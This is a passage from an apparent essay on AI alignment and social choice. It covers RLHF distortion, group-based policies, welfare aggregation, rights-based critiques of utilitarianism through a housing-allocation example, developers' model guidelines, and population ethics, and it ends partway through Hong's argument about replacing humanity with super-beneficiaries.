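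In practice, developers restrict how far training can move a model, and RLHF can then do far worse, with a distortion that grows exponentially with β. Suppose most comparisons involve a reply that the original model almost never gives. The fitted reward will describe that reply well but rank two common replies in the wrong order. Training can't make the rare reply common without changing the model more than the restriction allows, so it favours the worse of the two common replies. This proof requires the comparisons to cover very different replies from those the model usually gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared replies match the model's usual ones.

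Nash learning has the better guarantee, but it doesn't solve the original example. With only two replies and no restriction, it always gives A, because A wins 62% of the time. The bounds are for the worst case, so they don't measure how much welfare any deployed chatbot loses. They do apply to the method behind Chatbot Arena, which publicly ranks deployed models by fitting a single Bradley-Terry model to its visitors' votes. The top-ranked model could in principle be several times less useful to the average visitor than a lower-ranked one.

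### Different replies for different groups

The worst cases arise because everyone gets the same policy. With data on which group each user belonged to, the chatbot could give A to the 70% and B to the 30%, which would raise average welfare by 1.4 units compared with giving everyone B.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the distortion results to this case. A user may belong to several groups at once, such as nurses, parents and people over 60, and treating each combination separately would soon leave too little data for each. Their algorithm keeps a policy for each group, blends the policies of all the user's groups, and updates them after each comparison. They prove that with enough data, every group gets a guarantee at least as strong as the one Nash learning gives the whole population. If nearly all members of a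 group share a favourite that the model can give them, that group's distortion approaches 1.

One test of the new algorithm used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person and to calculate how satisfied each group would be. Distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08 with the new algorithm and 1.28 with Nash learning. Serving the four coffees at random scored 1.12, so Nash learning did worse than chance by this measure. Nash learning raised average welfare across the population but lowered it for several groups. In a second test, which used a language model's ratings in place of people's, distortion was 1.07 with the new algorithm and 1.36 with Nash learning.

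This approach requires developers to choose the groups in advance and know who belongs to each. It also works only when each person can have her own answer. Disagreements about a country's tax schedule or a bus timetable, for example, still require a single decision.

### Impact space

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) returns to explicit social objectives for decisions that affect many people. It assumes that we can describe every option by a fixed list of features, that each person's utility is a weighted sum of those features, and that we know which choices the system will face.

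Suppose an AI system decides which of two patients receives a kidney, and each patient is described by age and time on the waiting list. The system's impact is the average difference between the patients it picks and patients picked at random. For example, its patients might be 4 years younger and have waited 1 year less. Someone who gives 1 point to each year of youth and 3 to each year of waiting would score this system at 4 − 3 = 1. If they gave 5 points to each year of waiting instead, the score would be 4 − 5 = −1, and they would prefer random choices.

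Each person's utility is a weighted sum of the impacts, so total utility is too. The main theorem shows that the possible impacts form a convex set, so any mixture of two possible impacts is also possible. Maximising total utility then becomes a linear problem, which is much easier than searching through a model's parameters. The theorem also shows how to find a model that produces a given impact. The best system decides each case using the average of everyone's weights, although a model may only be able to approach this optimum.

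A designer can also set a floor for each person's utility. In the earlier example of two replies, if everyone's utility is measured relative to a coin toss between them, always giving B leaves the majority at −1 and the minority at +5, an average of +0.8. If the designer requires that nobody fall below −0.5, the best policy gives B 75% of the time, and the average is +0.4. If nobody may fall below 0, the coin toss is the only policy allowed. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a system with floors still maximises a weighted sum, with extra weight for the people whom the floors protect. With the floor at −0.5, the majority's weight rises from 0.7 to 1.5 while the minority's stays at 0.3.

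They also show that RLHF in this framework has the same effect on everyone's utility, on average, as picking a random contributor to the training data for each question and copying that person's choice, provided the training comparisons match the choices the system will face. With the two replies, such a system gives A 62% of the time, so average welfare is about 0.19 below the coin toss, compared with 0.8 below if it always gave A. The result is milder than in the work on distortion because the system gives A only as often as people choose it, instead of maximising reward.

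This difference also affects whether users have reason to be honest. If a system always gives the top reply in a Borda count, users can gain by exaggerating, as Harriet could when she shared a thermostat with Ivan. If people's honest choices always match their preferences and the system copies a random person's choice, lying can only make it copy a choice the liar didn't want. But copying people at random doesn't account for how much each person stands to gain or lose, and the team proves that this can lose almost all of the achievable welfare.

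They then calculated the effects of these rules from real people's choices about kidneys, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot replies. Among 2,387 people who had judged chatbot replies, maximising total welfare, using RLHF and copying people at random each left some of them worse off than random choices would have. Floors prevented this but lowered average welfare, mostly because accommodating a few people's preferences reduced everyone else's welfare. In the kidney and food data, people disagreed mostly about how much each feature mattered, not whether it counted for or against an option, so copying people at random lost only a limited share of the possible welfare.

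These results are calculated from fitted preferences, not measured from people using a deployed model. The participants who judged kidney cases were choosing between other people, so their utilities represent how closely the system follows their views about who should be treated, and the sum doesn't include the patients' own welfare.

### A higher total and a benefit for everyone

People who consult an AI system could often have managed without it, so a random choice is not always the right baseline. We can also ask whether the system leaves them better off than they would have been alone. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) defines uplift as achieving this for every type of user. The paper studies systems that offer a shortlist, such as a few films or routes, from which users pick with some chance of error.

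A hypothetical film service has 100 users. Ninety want the same thriller, nine want the same comedy and one wants a documentary, and nobody values any other film. Each user has a 50% chance of finding the right film by searching alone, and a 90% chance if it appears on a shortlist of two. The service maximises the number of users who find their film by always listing the thriller and the comedy, which raises that number from 50 to about 89. But the person who wants the documentary now never finds it.

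A fixed list of two films always leaves out the third, but choosing the list at random can give everybody a chance. Suppose the service lists the thriller and comedy 40% of the time, the thriller and documentary 40%, and the comedy and documentary 20%. The thriller's fans then succeed 72% of the time and everyone else 54%. All do better than they would alone, but the expected number of successes falls from about 89 to about 70.

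Song and colleagues prove that a system can always reach the highest total without randomness. The total from a random list is an average of the totals from fixed lists, so at least one fixed list does at least as well. They also prove that some randomness can produce uplift where a more predictable system fails to. Finding the list with the highest total is computationally hard in general, although they solved cases with 20 items and 720 user types. In their simulations, requiring uplift usually lowered the highest achievable total, especially when a few types made up most of the population.

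Their work also gives a reason to think that copying people's preferences is not always the best way to help them. Someone who cares only about getting her favourite film does best if the system ranks it first and the film she likes least second, because she is unlikely to confuse the two. A system that ranked films exactly as she does would tend to show her favourite beside a close rival, and she would pick the wrong one more often.

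Sometimes no system can achieve uplift. A user who always finds the right film by herself can't gain from a shortlist, so if one type of user is like this, a designer can promise at most that nobody will be worse off.

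## Equality and rights: Kymlicka's case against maximising welfare

A film service that maximises the number of satisfied users may never list a documentary that only one of them wants. That user loses little, but the same method can be used to allocate housing, where people have more to lose.

Suppose a town uses an AI system to allocate 40 vacant flats on a public housing estate. The 40 households in greatest need belong to a religious minority, and 600 of the estate's residents want to keep them out. Each minority household would gain 30 points of welfare a year from a flat, and each objecting resident would lose one point a year if they moved in. The next 40 households on the list belong to the majority and would gain 20 points each. Giving the flats to the minority households would add 40 × 30 − 600 = 600 points a year, and giving them to the majority households would add 40 × 20 = 800.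 A system that maximises total welfare would therefore keep the minority households out, even if all these figures are accurate.

### Two arguments for maximising

Why should anyone maximise the total? Kymlicka distinguishes two arguments that utilitarians often run together. The first starts from equality.

1. People matter, and they matter equally.
2. So we should give equal weight to each person's interests.
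3. So the right act is the one that maximises utility (here, welfare).

On this argument, maximising welfare is a by-product of treating people as equals. On the second, our basic duty is to bring about valuable states of affairs, and the most valuable state is the one with the most welfare. We count everyone's welfare equally only because a unit of it adds the same amount to the total, whoever has it.

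With a fixed set of people, both arguments recommend the same acts, but Kymlicka thinks the second is not a theory of how to treat people as equals. He asks to whom we would owe its duty to maximise value. We can't owe it to the total, since a total has no interests. If we say we owe it to the people who would benefit, we have returned to the first argument. Otherwise, people matter only as places where welfare occurs. He compares the resulting ideal to an aesthetic one, like wanting the world to contain as much beauty as possible. The ideal of maximising welfare might be worth having, but it isn't a form of concern for people, and it would favour creating extra people whenever they raised the total.

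A utilitarian can reply that this is a caricature. *Types of Utilitarianism* does define impartiality in terms of quantities, as the view that a given amount of well-being is equally valuable no matter who has it. But she can say that the amount is valuable because of the person whose life it improves. A paramedic who tries to save as many crash victims as possible need not think of them as containers for survival. She cares about the number because she wants to save each of them. This explains well why someone might maximise, but it relies on the premise that each person matters, so it defends the first argument more than the second.

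Kymlicka first drew the distinction in a 1988 article about John Rawls. Rawls had blamed the faults of utilitarianism on its being teleological, meaning that it defines the good independently of the right and then defines the right as whatever maximises the good. Kymlicka answered that the first argument is not teleological, because it begins with a person's right to equal treatment, yet it produces the same faults. Seleme (2004), in *¿Puede el utilitarismo ser deontológico?*, defends Rawls by pointing out that he was discussing utilitarianism as the final standard of right action, with no higher principle above it. In Seleme's view, even Kymlicka's egalitarian version remains teleological.

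Seleme's point raises a difficulty for anyone who accepts the first argument. If equal treatment is the higher principle, adding up welfare is only a procedure for achieving it, and we should drop the procedure wherever it fails. Kymlicka welcomes this conclusion, since he argues that utilitarianism fails by its own standard of equal concern.

The first argument has a familiar gap, since a prioritarian also treats everyone alike but doesn't maximise the sum. Kymlicka concentrates on a different gap, which is that step 2 gives equal weight to each person's interests without showing that every interest deserves weight.

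### What the neighbours want for other people

Kymlicka takes his first exclusion from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who distinguishes personal preferences, about what people want for themselves, from external preferences, about what others should have or do. The 600 residents have an external preference. If the system counts it, the minority households lose their flats because other people think those households matter less. But the argument for counting everybody's interests starts from the premise that everybody matters equally. Kymlicka concludes that a utilitarian who accepts that argument must leave external preferences out. Admitting the minority then wins by 1,200 to 800.

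Dworkin also argued that external preferences give some people a double vote. If residents who never swim support a new pool for the sake of those who do, the swimmers benefit from the supporters' preferences as well as their own. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that each supporter still counts only once, and that ignoring the supporters would mean not counting them at all. Kymlicka's version of the argument survives this reply because he objects to the content of external preferences, not to how often they are counted.

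However, a rule against all external preferences has some odd results. If another 100 residents want the minority admitted because they think it is fair, the rule ignores them too, along with a mother's wish that her son should get a flat. John Harsanyi proposed excluding only hostile preferences, such as those based on malice or envy. That keeps the mother's wish, but somebody has to decide which preferences are hostile. A resident who says that flats should go to those who have lived in the town longest may be expressing a view about fairness, or may favour that criterion because it would exclude minority families who arrived recently.

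Dworkin recognised that prejudice can also shape what people want for themselves. A resident may want neighbours with whom she feels at ease, but feel at ease only with members of her own religion. Her preference is still about her own life. If welfare is pleasure, there may be no preference for the designer to exclude, because the point she loses is distress. Kymlicka could grant that the distress is real and still deny that she is entitled to have it relieved by making the other households worse off. But that is a claim about what people owe one another, so the designer can no longer get the answer just by deleting a class of preferences.

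If the town trains the system to predict residents' satisfaction a year after each allocation, 600 one-point drops caused by prejudice will look the same as 600 caused by a noisy boiler. Deleting religion from the applicants' records won't help much, since names and previous addresses can reveal it. Ignoring neighbours' satisfaction altogether would also mean ignoring complaints about violence or broken lifts. A more useful approach is to change only the applicants' religion and the details that reveal it, then check whether the recommendation changes.

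Many utilitarians would rather count every effect for as long as it lasts. The residents' discomfort may fade after a year, while the flats will house people for ten. Admitting the minority then scores 12,000 − 600 = 11,400 over the decade, and passing them over scores 8,000. This is a fair correction, but if 6,000 people across the town object, the score for admission falls to 6,000 and the system excludes the minority again. Kymlicka objects that the minority's claim to a home shouldn't depend on how many people dislike them.

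### Wanting more than a fair share

Now suppose nobody on the estate minds who moves in. Martin lives alone in one flat and wants the vacant flat next door for his model railway. He would gain 35 points a year from it, and the household at the top of the list would gain 30. His preference concerns only his own life, so it passes Dworkin's test, and total welfare would be higher if he got the flat.

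Kymlicka calls preferences like Martin's selfish because Martin already has his fair share and wants part of someone else's. He doesn't mean that it is wrong to want things for oneself. The utilitarian philosopher R. M. Hare thought that equal concern means imagining ourselves in each person's position and giving weight to whatever that person wants. Kymlicka thinks this misunderstands equal concern, because I can care about my neighbour as much as myself without believing that his desire for my home gives him any claim to it. Following Rawls, he holds that we should work out fair shares first and expect people to adjust their plans to them.

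Utilitarians reply that such cases are rare. *The Equality Objection*, a chapter of the same online textbook as *Types of Utilitarianism*, points out that most goods have diminishing marginal utility, so the more of a good someone has, the less she gains from a further unit. A second flat is seldom worth as much to a man living alone as a first is to a family. Venkatesh, in *Utilitarianism and the Social Nature of Persons*, also defends utilitarianism against the charge that it is not egalitarian enough, and discusses relative poverty and social hierarchy as well as diminishing marginal utility. Utilitarians can also appeal to incentives, since giving extra flats to people with expensive hobbies would encourage more people to take up such hobbies.

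These replies explain why a utilitarian town would usually spread its flats widely, but not what is wrong with Martin's claim if he really would gain 35 points and nobody would copy him. Kymlicka can explain that, but he needs an account of fair shares that doesn't come from adding up welfare. One flat per household is a reasonable start. But if Martin used a wheelchair and needed more space for his equipment, many people would say one small flat was less than his fair share. To see why, we have to consider how the extra space would affect his life. So we may still need information about welfare to set the shares, even if the shares then limit what anyone can gain by wanting more.

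### Promises and special relationships

Six months ago, the town promised flat 7 to the Okafor family in writing, and they gave up their old tenancy. Last week another household joined the list. It would gain 31 points from flat 7, and the Okafors would gain 30.

In Kymlicka's own example, someone who lends me ten dollars is entitled to get it back, even if a third person could make better use of it. A utilitarian looks only at the consequences, such as her disappointment and other people's reluctance to lend if I refuse. For Kymlicka, I have a duty to repay her because she lent me the money. In the same way, the Okafors have a claim because of the letter. The town's system might well keep the promise, since breaking it could easily reduce trust by more than one point. But it would weigh the promise only by how it expected people to react, and that expectation would change if the Okafors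 were unusually forgiving.

Kymlicka also thinks we have special duties to friends and family. These have no place in a housing department, where an official who favoured her cousin for a flat would be corrupt. The town's own special relationships come from its history, for example with families whose homes it may have demolished to build the estate. A designer who agrees with Kymlicka has to give the system that history, because estimates of what each household would gain don't include it.

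### The separateness of persons

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls complains that utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons. A woman may sensibly accept the pain of having a tooth treated today so that she has less pain later. In his view, utilitarians extend this reasoning from one life to a whole society. But when the system keeps 40 households in damp hostels to spare 600 residents some discomfort, nobody experiences the higher total welfare, and the people in the hostels don't get the benefit.

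The objection is persuasive in this case, but it can't be that nobody should ever bear a loss for someone else's benefit. If the system admits the 40 neediest households, it denies flats to 40 others who wanted them, without compensation. Rawls's principles require the rich to accept less than they could otherwise have. So an opponent of utilitarianism has to say which losses are fair to impose. Prioritarians and followers of Rawls judge this by how badly off each person would be, while Kymlicka considers whether the people who gain had a legitimate claim to the gain.

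A utilitarian can also deny that she ignores the separateness of people. She knows that the residents and the households are different people, and she thinks each person's life matters for its own sake. She also believes that a large enough benefit to some can justify a loss to others, as nearly everyone does when a council closes a road for a hospital. Her difficulty is that the same reasoning could justify letting a group humiliate one of its members if the others enjoyed it enough.

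### Tasioulas's three Ps

Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, thinks that some form of preference utilitarianism is close to the default view among leading figures in AI, partly because computer scientists and economists are used to optimising. He mainly targets Stuart Russell, asking what would be wrong with feeding a few Christians to the lions if enough Romans want to watch and all that matters is satisfying preferences. Russell would give no weight to a sadist's preference for other people's suffering. But some spectators may just enjoy a day out with their friends, and the same objection applies to them. More fundamentally, Tasioulas argues that ethics includes thinking about what our preferences should be, so it can't treat them as the final measure of value.

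Tasioulas proposes a "humanistic" ethics of AI with three features, which he calls the three Ps: pluralism, procedures and participation. Pluralism holds that there are many values, including achievement, friendship, justice and mercy, and that no single one explains the others. He also argues that some values are incommensurable, so a decision may have several good answers and no best one. Some apparent inconsistency between judges may therefore be reasonable variation. He gives the example of bail, where treating the decision purely as a prediction of whether the accused will flee or reoffend leaves out the seriousness of the charge and the effect on the accused's dependants.

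Second, he argues that we care about how a decision is made as well as what it achieves. Accuracy may be nearly all that matters in a cancer diagnosis, and we may not mind whether a person or a machine makes it. In criminal sentencing, a robot judge might be less biased than a human one and still deprive the defendant of something important, because it is not a fellow citizen and cannot answer for its decision as a human judge can. He also asks whether a defendant could understand the machine's explanation as a reason for sending him to prison. Public housing seems to fall between these cases. An applicant wants her need assessed accurately, but if the town turns her down, she also wants reasons she can understand and challenge.

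Participation is the last of the three. Tasioulas thinks that well-being consists largely in taking an active part in worthwhile pursuits. A government that put a happiness drug in the water supply would make people feel good without their doing anything to achieve it. Similarly, he says that a basic income might replace the wages people lose to automation, but not the fulfilment they got from work. He also thinks that taking part in political decisions affirms people's status as free and equal citizens, regardless of how good the decisions are.

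The housing estate shows how these values can conflict. If the town let residents participate by voting on who moves in, they would vote to exclude the minority. Tasioulas can answer this case because he believes in rights that set strong barriers to what anyone may do to a person. He doesn't give a general formula for resolving such conflicts, and his view of incommensurability implies that we shouldn't expect one. A designer could still apply his view by building a system that discards allocations that violate applicants' rights, shortlists the rest, explains what each would sacrifice, and leaves the final choice to officials who answer to the public.

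A utilitarian can accept much of this, because applicants resent decisions they can't understand, officials make fewer mistakes when people can appeal, and citizens who take part in decisions may be happier. Ng thinks that most objections to welfarism probably treat something that matters only for its effects on welfare as if it were valuable in itself. To decide between him and Tasioulas, we have to imagine a procedure without such effects. Suppose a secret algorithm allocated flats exactly as a fair hearing would, and nobody ever found out or felt any worse. Tasioulas would say that applicants had still lost something, while Ng would say that no one's life had gone worse and that our discomfort comes from habits that serve us well in ordinary cases.

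### The indirect reply

So far, the system has decided each case by comparing totals. Many utilitarians think this is a bad way to promote welfare. They distinguish the standard for what makes an act or rule right from the decision procedure an agent uses to choose. Welfare can be the standard even if agents should hardly ever calculate it.

A rule utilitarian says that an act is right if it follows the rules whose general acceptance would produce the most welfare. Hare instead kept the utilitarian standard for individual acts but described two levels of thinking. At the everyday level, we follow simple principles such as keeping promises. At the critical level, when we have time and good information, we use utilitarian reasoning to choose those principles and settle conflicts between them.

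Applied to the estate, the argument is that members of the minority can't plan their lives if neighbours can vote them out. Residents who learned that hostility affected allocations would have a reason to exaggerate it, and politicians would have a reason to stir it up. Officials who calculated case by case would make mistakes, probably in favour of the people they knew best. A firm rule that nobody's religion may affect an allocation avoids these problems. It may sometimes lower total welfare, but over the years it should produce more than calculating each time would. James Wood Bailey makes a broader case of this kind in *Utilitarianism, Institutions, and Justice* (1997). He argues that, for real people living under well-designed institutions, utilitarianism would not recommend the horrible acts it seems to permit, such as murdering one unsuspecting person to save five others who are dying.

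This is a strong reply, and parts of it apply to machines as well as people. The argument from error would weaken as the system's predictions improved, as it did for the rule against overruling Leon, but the arguments about security and incentives would not. Residents who knew that hostility could change the outcome would still have a reason to show more of it, however good the system's predictions were.

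Utilitarians still have to explain why an agent should obey the rule even when the agent knows that breaking the rule would do more good. They may answer that an agent who is ready to make exceptions will make too many, or that people would lose confidence if they found out. But the second answer suggests keeping the exceptions secret. Venkatesh discusses this problem of secrecy, or "esotericism", and whether utilitarianism is self-effacing, meaning that it implies people should not believe in it or be guided by it. A town that published a rule against discrimination but programmed secret exceptions into its software would be doing what critics of utilitarianism fear, and the danger of discovery would be a weak safeguard if discovery were unlikely.

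Kymlicka raises a different doubt, that indirect utilitarians give the wrong reason for their rules even if the rules are right. On their account, the residents' wish to exclude the minority is as legitimate as any other preference. It counts when we choose the rule, but it is outweighed because rules that satisfied it would do more harm than good. Similarly, they think breaking a promise is wrong because it weakens a useful practice. Kymlicka thinks the wrong in each case is done to the person who had the claim. The Okafors, for example, would expect the town to apologise for breaking its promise to them, not for damaging public confidence in its letters.

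A utilitarian can reply that it is not strange to explain rights by the good they do. The rule exists because people like the Okafors need to be able to rely on what the town tells them, so the explanation does mention them. She may add that if both sides recommend the same rule, the town doesn't need to settle the philosophical disagreement.

But the reason for a rule affects when people will change it. Suppose the town reviews its allocation rules every five years, and hostility to the minority has grown from 600 people to 6,000. An indirect utilitarian has to consider whether the rule protecting the minority still increases welfare overall. She will probably keep it, since growing hostility also makes protection more urgent. Kymlicka wouldn't count the hostility as a reason to change the rule at all. If a machine helps to revise its own rules, or applies them to situations nobody foresaw,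 its designers need to specify which of these reasons it should act on.

### Constraints, penalties and justified rules

A designer can build a right into a system in several ways. Let W be total welfare and V the number of households that the system passes over because of their religion. With a penalty, the system maximises

W − P × V

where P is the size of the penalty. With a constraint, it maximises W among the options for which V = 0.

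In the original case, excluding the minority scores 800 − 40P and admitting them scores 600, so any penalty above 5 protects them. If 6,000 people object, the penalty has to be above 140. The designer could set P at a million to avoid having to adjust it, but the system would then leave flats empty to avoid tiny risks of discrimination. If it estimates a one in 10,000 chance that offering a flat to a particular household would be discriminatory, it subtracts 100 points, which is more than any flat is worth to anybody.

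An absolute constraint is also hard to apply when outcomes are uncertain. If the system must never take any chance of discriminating, it can't allocate anything, so the designer might tell it to block a decision only when the chance is above 5%. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith showed in 2006 why such thresholds are awkward. Two independent decisions with a 4% risk each are acceptable separately, but together they have a 7.84% chance of at least one violation (1 − 0.96²), so the system would have to reject the pair if it considered them as a single decision.

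Some systems that engineers describe as constrained really use an adjustable penalty. During training, the designer sets a limit c on the average number of violations and has the system maximise

E[W] − λ × (E[V] − c)

where E means the expected value and λ is a penalty that rises while violations are above the limit and falls while they are below it. If c is one violation per 100 decisions, the trained system can meet its target by wronging one applicant in every 100. That may be acceptable for late replies to emails. A right belongs to each applicant, and a good average does nothing for the one who loses.

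It also matters whether the system counts only its own violations or everyone's. Suppose a private landlord will refuse two minority families unless the town's system refuses one. A system that minimises discrimination across the whole town would refuse the one. Robert Nozick called this kind of approach a "utilitarianism of rights" and contrasted it with "side constraints", which limit what an agent may do itself, even to prevent more violations by others. For the town's flats, a side constraint is easier to build, because the designer can remove forbidden options before the system ranks the rest, without having to predict what every landlord will do.

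A designer who justifies a rule by its effects on welfare can implement it as either a penalty or a constraint. Nobody could tell from the running system's behaviour whether its designer agreed with Kymlicka or with Hare. Their disagreement affects who may change the rule and what evidence would count as a reason for changing it.

### What two AI developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a long document about how their models should behave, and neither document adopts utilitarianism.

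The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 favours "cultivating good values and judgment over strict rules". It asks Claude to weigh many considerations when deciding whether to help, including people's welfare, privacy, autonomy, and equal and fair treatment. This is closer to Tasioulas's pluralism than to a welfare function. It asks for "calibrated uncertainty" about moral theories instead of "adopting a fixed framework". It also says Claude should suspect its reasoning has gone wrong if it reaches a conclusion that seriously conflicts with values most people share.

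The same document contains a short list of hard constraints, such as never helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties. Claude should not weigh these against other considerations, because they limit "the space of acceptable actions". They work as side constraints, restricting what Claude does without requiring it to stop others from doing the same things. Anthropic's case for them is partly indirect. It accepts that the constraints may in some situations "feel (or even are) wrong", but keeps them because it thinks reliability is worth that risk.

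OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on an order of authority, in which OpenAI's rules override a developer's instructions, which override a user's. The February 2025 edition describes the company's general goals as "too broad to dictate specific actions" when they conflict. It tells the model to consider OpenAI's aim of benefiting humanity when interpreting the rules, but not to "directly try to benefit humanity" unless someone instructs it to. This resembles Hare's two levels, with the company doing the critical thinking and the model following the principles. A utilitarian could endorse the arrangement if the company chose the principles well.

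If the town asked either company's model to respect the residents' wishes, that company's document would give the model grounds to refuse. Anthropic's says that a business using Claude may not have it illegally discriminate against users by protected characteristics. OpenAI's says models should not discriminate by protected traits unless the trait is legally and directly relevant to the task. Both provisions refer to the law, which helps in countries that ban religious discrimination in housing. Where the law allowed the town to exclude the minority, Claude would have to judge what fair treatment required, and OpenAI's model would have to decide whether religion was really relevant to who needs a flat.

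## Whose welfare counts: future people, animals and AI systems

It was clear whose welfare the town's allocation system should count, because every applicant and resident already existed. Larger choices often change who will exist. Climate policy affects how many people are born in 2100, farming policy affects how many chickens live and in what conditions, and a company that could build sentient AI systems would decide how many to run. Even with an account of welfare and a rule for combining it, a designer has no usable objective until she decides whose welfare to include.

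### Total and average welfare

Suppose an AI planner can bring about one of two futures. In the first, 10 billion people live at a welfare level of 8, on a scale where a life at 0 is neither worth living nor worth avoiding. In the second, a trillion people live at 0.1. Total utilitarianism favours the second future because its total welfare is higher (100 billion against 80 billion), while average utilitarianism favours the first because its average welfare is higher (8 against 0.1). The two theories always agree when the number of people is the same in both futures.

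The position of zero now matters too. When the island chose its bus timetable, starting Rosa's scale in the wrong place didn't change which option had the highest sum. But if a life is worth living only above 0.2, each of the trillion people is at −0.1 rather than 0.1, and their total is −100 billion. The surveys behind the WELLBY don't include a question about where that point lies.

Derek Parfit coined the term "repugnant conclusion" for the claim that, for any population of excellent lives, a large enough population of lives barely worth living would be better. Total utilitarianism implies this claim, but it also follows from an argument that doesn't assume total welfare is what matters.

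1. Start with 10 billion people at 8.
2. Raise them all to 8.1 and add 10 billion people at 2, who harm nobody and are glad to be alive. This seems to be an improvement.
3. Now put all 20 billion at 6. The worse-off half gain 4 points each and the better-off half lose 2.1, so this seems to be another improvement.
4. So 20 billion people at 6 are better than 10 billion at 8. By repeating these steps with suitable numbers, we eventually reach a vast population at 0.1.

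Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the steps, or deny that if B is better than A and C is better than B, then C is better than A.

An average utilitarian rejects step 2, because the newcomers lower the average. In *Against the Repugnant Conclusion*, the economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2023), defends this position for families and governments. Parents deciding whether to have another child can compare a family in which the child exists and counts equally with one without the child. He thinks it makes no sense to give the child weight in the second family. He would accept a world population that shrank for generations while living standards rose, as long as it stayed large enough to sustain a modern civilisation.

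Quiggin's reasoning works well for a couple who don't want a third child, but averaging welfare gives strange results in other cases. If everyone alive has a welfare of −10, adding a billion people at −9 raises the average, although it only adds misery. Parfit also pointed out that if the ancient Egyptians were happy enough, having children today could lower the average across history, so we would need to know how happy they were before deciding whether to have children.

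Another option is to count only the welfare above some critical level, such as 0.5.

| Rule | 10 billion at 8 | 1 trillion at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 80 billion | **100 billion** |
| Average | **8** | 0.1 |
| Total above a critical level of 0.5 | **75 billion** | −400 billion |

This avoids the repugnant conclusion in its original form, but a life at 0.3 now counts as −0.2. Adding 100 such lives scores −20, while adding one person in torment at −10 scores −10.5, so the rule ranks adding the person in torment as better. Philosophers call this the sadistic conclusion, and average utilitarianism also implies it.

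### Arrhenius's theorems

The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius showed that such trouble is unavoidable. In a theorem published in 2000, he set out three modest conditions for ranking populations. One is that if two populations are the same size and everyone in the first is better off than everyone in the second, the first is better. He proved that any welfarist ranking that meets all three conditions implies at least one of the following:

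- the repugnant conclusion
- the sadistic conclusion
- the anti-egalitarian conclusion, that a population in which everyone is equally well off can be worse than an unequal one of the same size with lower average welfare

He later proved similar theorems from weaker conditions. None of them shows which condition we should give up, so total utilitarians can cite them in their defence, because their critics must also accept something unattractive. The theorems also show that a designer can't find a formula that gives a complete ranking of populations and fits all these intuitions. The AI researcher Peter Eckersley later applied the theorems to the objectives of AI systems.

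### Two settings for a welfare function

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider what a very powerful AI would do if it sincerely maximised human welfare. They use a family of welfare functions with two adjustable numbers. At each moment, society's score is essentially

N^ν × u( ((c₁^μ + … + c_N^μ) / N)^(1/μ) )

where N is the number of people, c₁ is what person 1 consumes, and u turns consumption into utility (here, welfare). The planner adds up these scores over time, discounts later ones, and multiplies each by the probability that humanity still exists. (Growiec and Prettner leave out the division by N, but the average view requires it.)

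The parameter μ sets the aversion to inequality, as q did in Berdoz and Wattenhofer's formula. The formula uses the average when μ is 1 and approaches maximin as μ goes to minus infinity. The parameter ν sets how much population size counts, from not at all at 0 to fully at 1.

| Case | μ | ν | What the AI would do, according to Growiec and Prettner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benthamite | 1 | 1 | Create as many people as possible, with lives barely worth living |
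| Millian | 1 | 0 | Keep the population small, by anything from birth control to killing |
| Rawlsian | → −∞ | 0 | Redistribute until everyone consumes the same |

The Benthamite result is too strong as a prediction. Suppose there are enough resources to keep 1,000 people at the point where life is only just worth living, and welfare is the natural logarithm of a person's share, measured in units of that minimum. With 100 people, each has 10 units and a welfare of 2.3, for a total of 230. With 900 people, each has a welfare of about 0.1, for a total of 95. The total is highest with about 368 people at a welfare of 1, so the AI would stop there. People would be much worse off than in the population of 100, but their lives would be well above the point of being barely worth living. The repugnant conclusion is about which populations would be better if they existed, but there may not be enough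 resources to support a large enough one.

Killing in the Millian case also depends on the AI taking a new average at each moment, which leaves out the dead, as Hibbard's did. An AI that instead averaged over the whole lives of everyone who ever lived would usually lower its score by cutting a good life short, though it might still prevent births.

Intermediate values of ν still lead to the repugnant conclusion, but only with a larger population. If we apply ν directly to the welfare levels in the two futures, the future with a trillion people ranks higher only if ν is above about 0.95. At 0.5 it ranks far lower, but a future with 64 trillion people at 0.1 would rank equal to the one with 10 billion.

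Growiec and Prettner multiply every score by the probability that humans survive, so a future with happy AI systems but no people scores zero. Under their preferred assumptions about risk, a planner would give up a great deal to make extinction less likely, and might forgo the technology if the risk could not be eliminated. A planner who counted the welfare of AI systems might decide differently, even with the same estimates of risk.

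### The utility monster

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick imagines a "utility monster" that always gains more from a resource than anyone else loses by giving it up. If a loaf of bread is worth 5 points of welfare to a starving man and 50 to the monster, a utilitarian must give the monster that loaf and every loaf after it, even if everyone else starves to death.

Quiggin replies that people aren't utility monsters. A trillionaire gets so little from an extra pound that small gains to a hundred other people outweigh his loss. That is a good answer for human beings, who become sated, but software may be different. Even if each AI system became sated, its owner could use the next unit of resources to run another copy. The utility monster would then be a population of copies, and extra resources would keep producing as much welfare as before.

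The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom call such systems "super-beneficiaries". Besides being easy to copy, they might live through hundreds of subjective years in a short time, or feel pleasures that no human brain can produce. People disagree about whether a subjective year of faster experience contains as much welfare as an ordinary year.

### Hong's replacement argument

Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, asks whether a welfarist can justify keeping humanity if super-beneficiaries exist. He supposes that the resources for one happy human could support ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times the human's welfare.

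1. Replacing one happy human with ten super-beneficiaries makes the world better.
2. Start with a world of 100 humans and replace them one at a time. By step 1, each world is better than the last.
3. So the world with 1,000 super-beneficiaries and no humans is the best in the series.
4. We ought to bring about the best outcome available (consequentialism).
5. So we ought to replace humanity.

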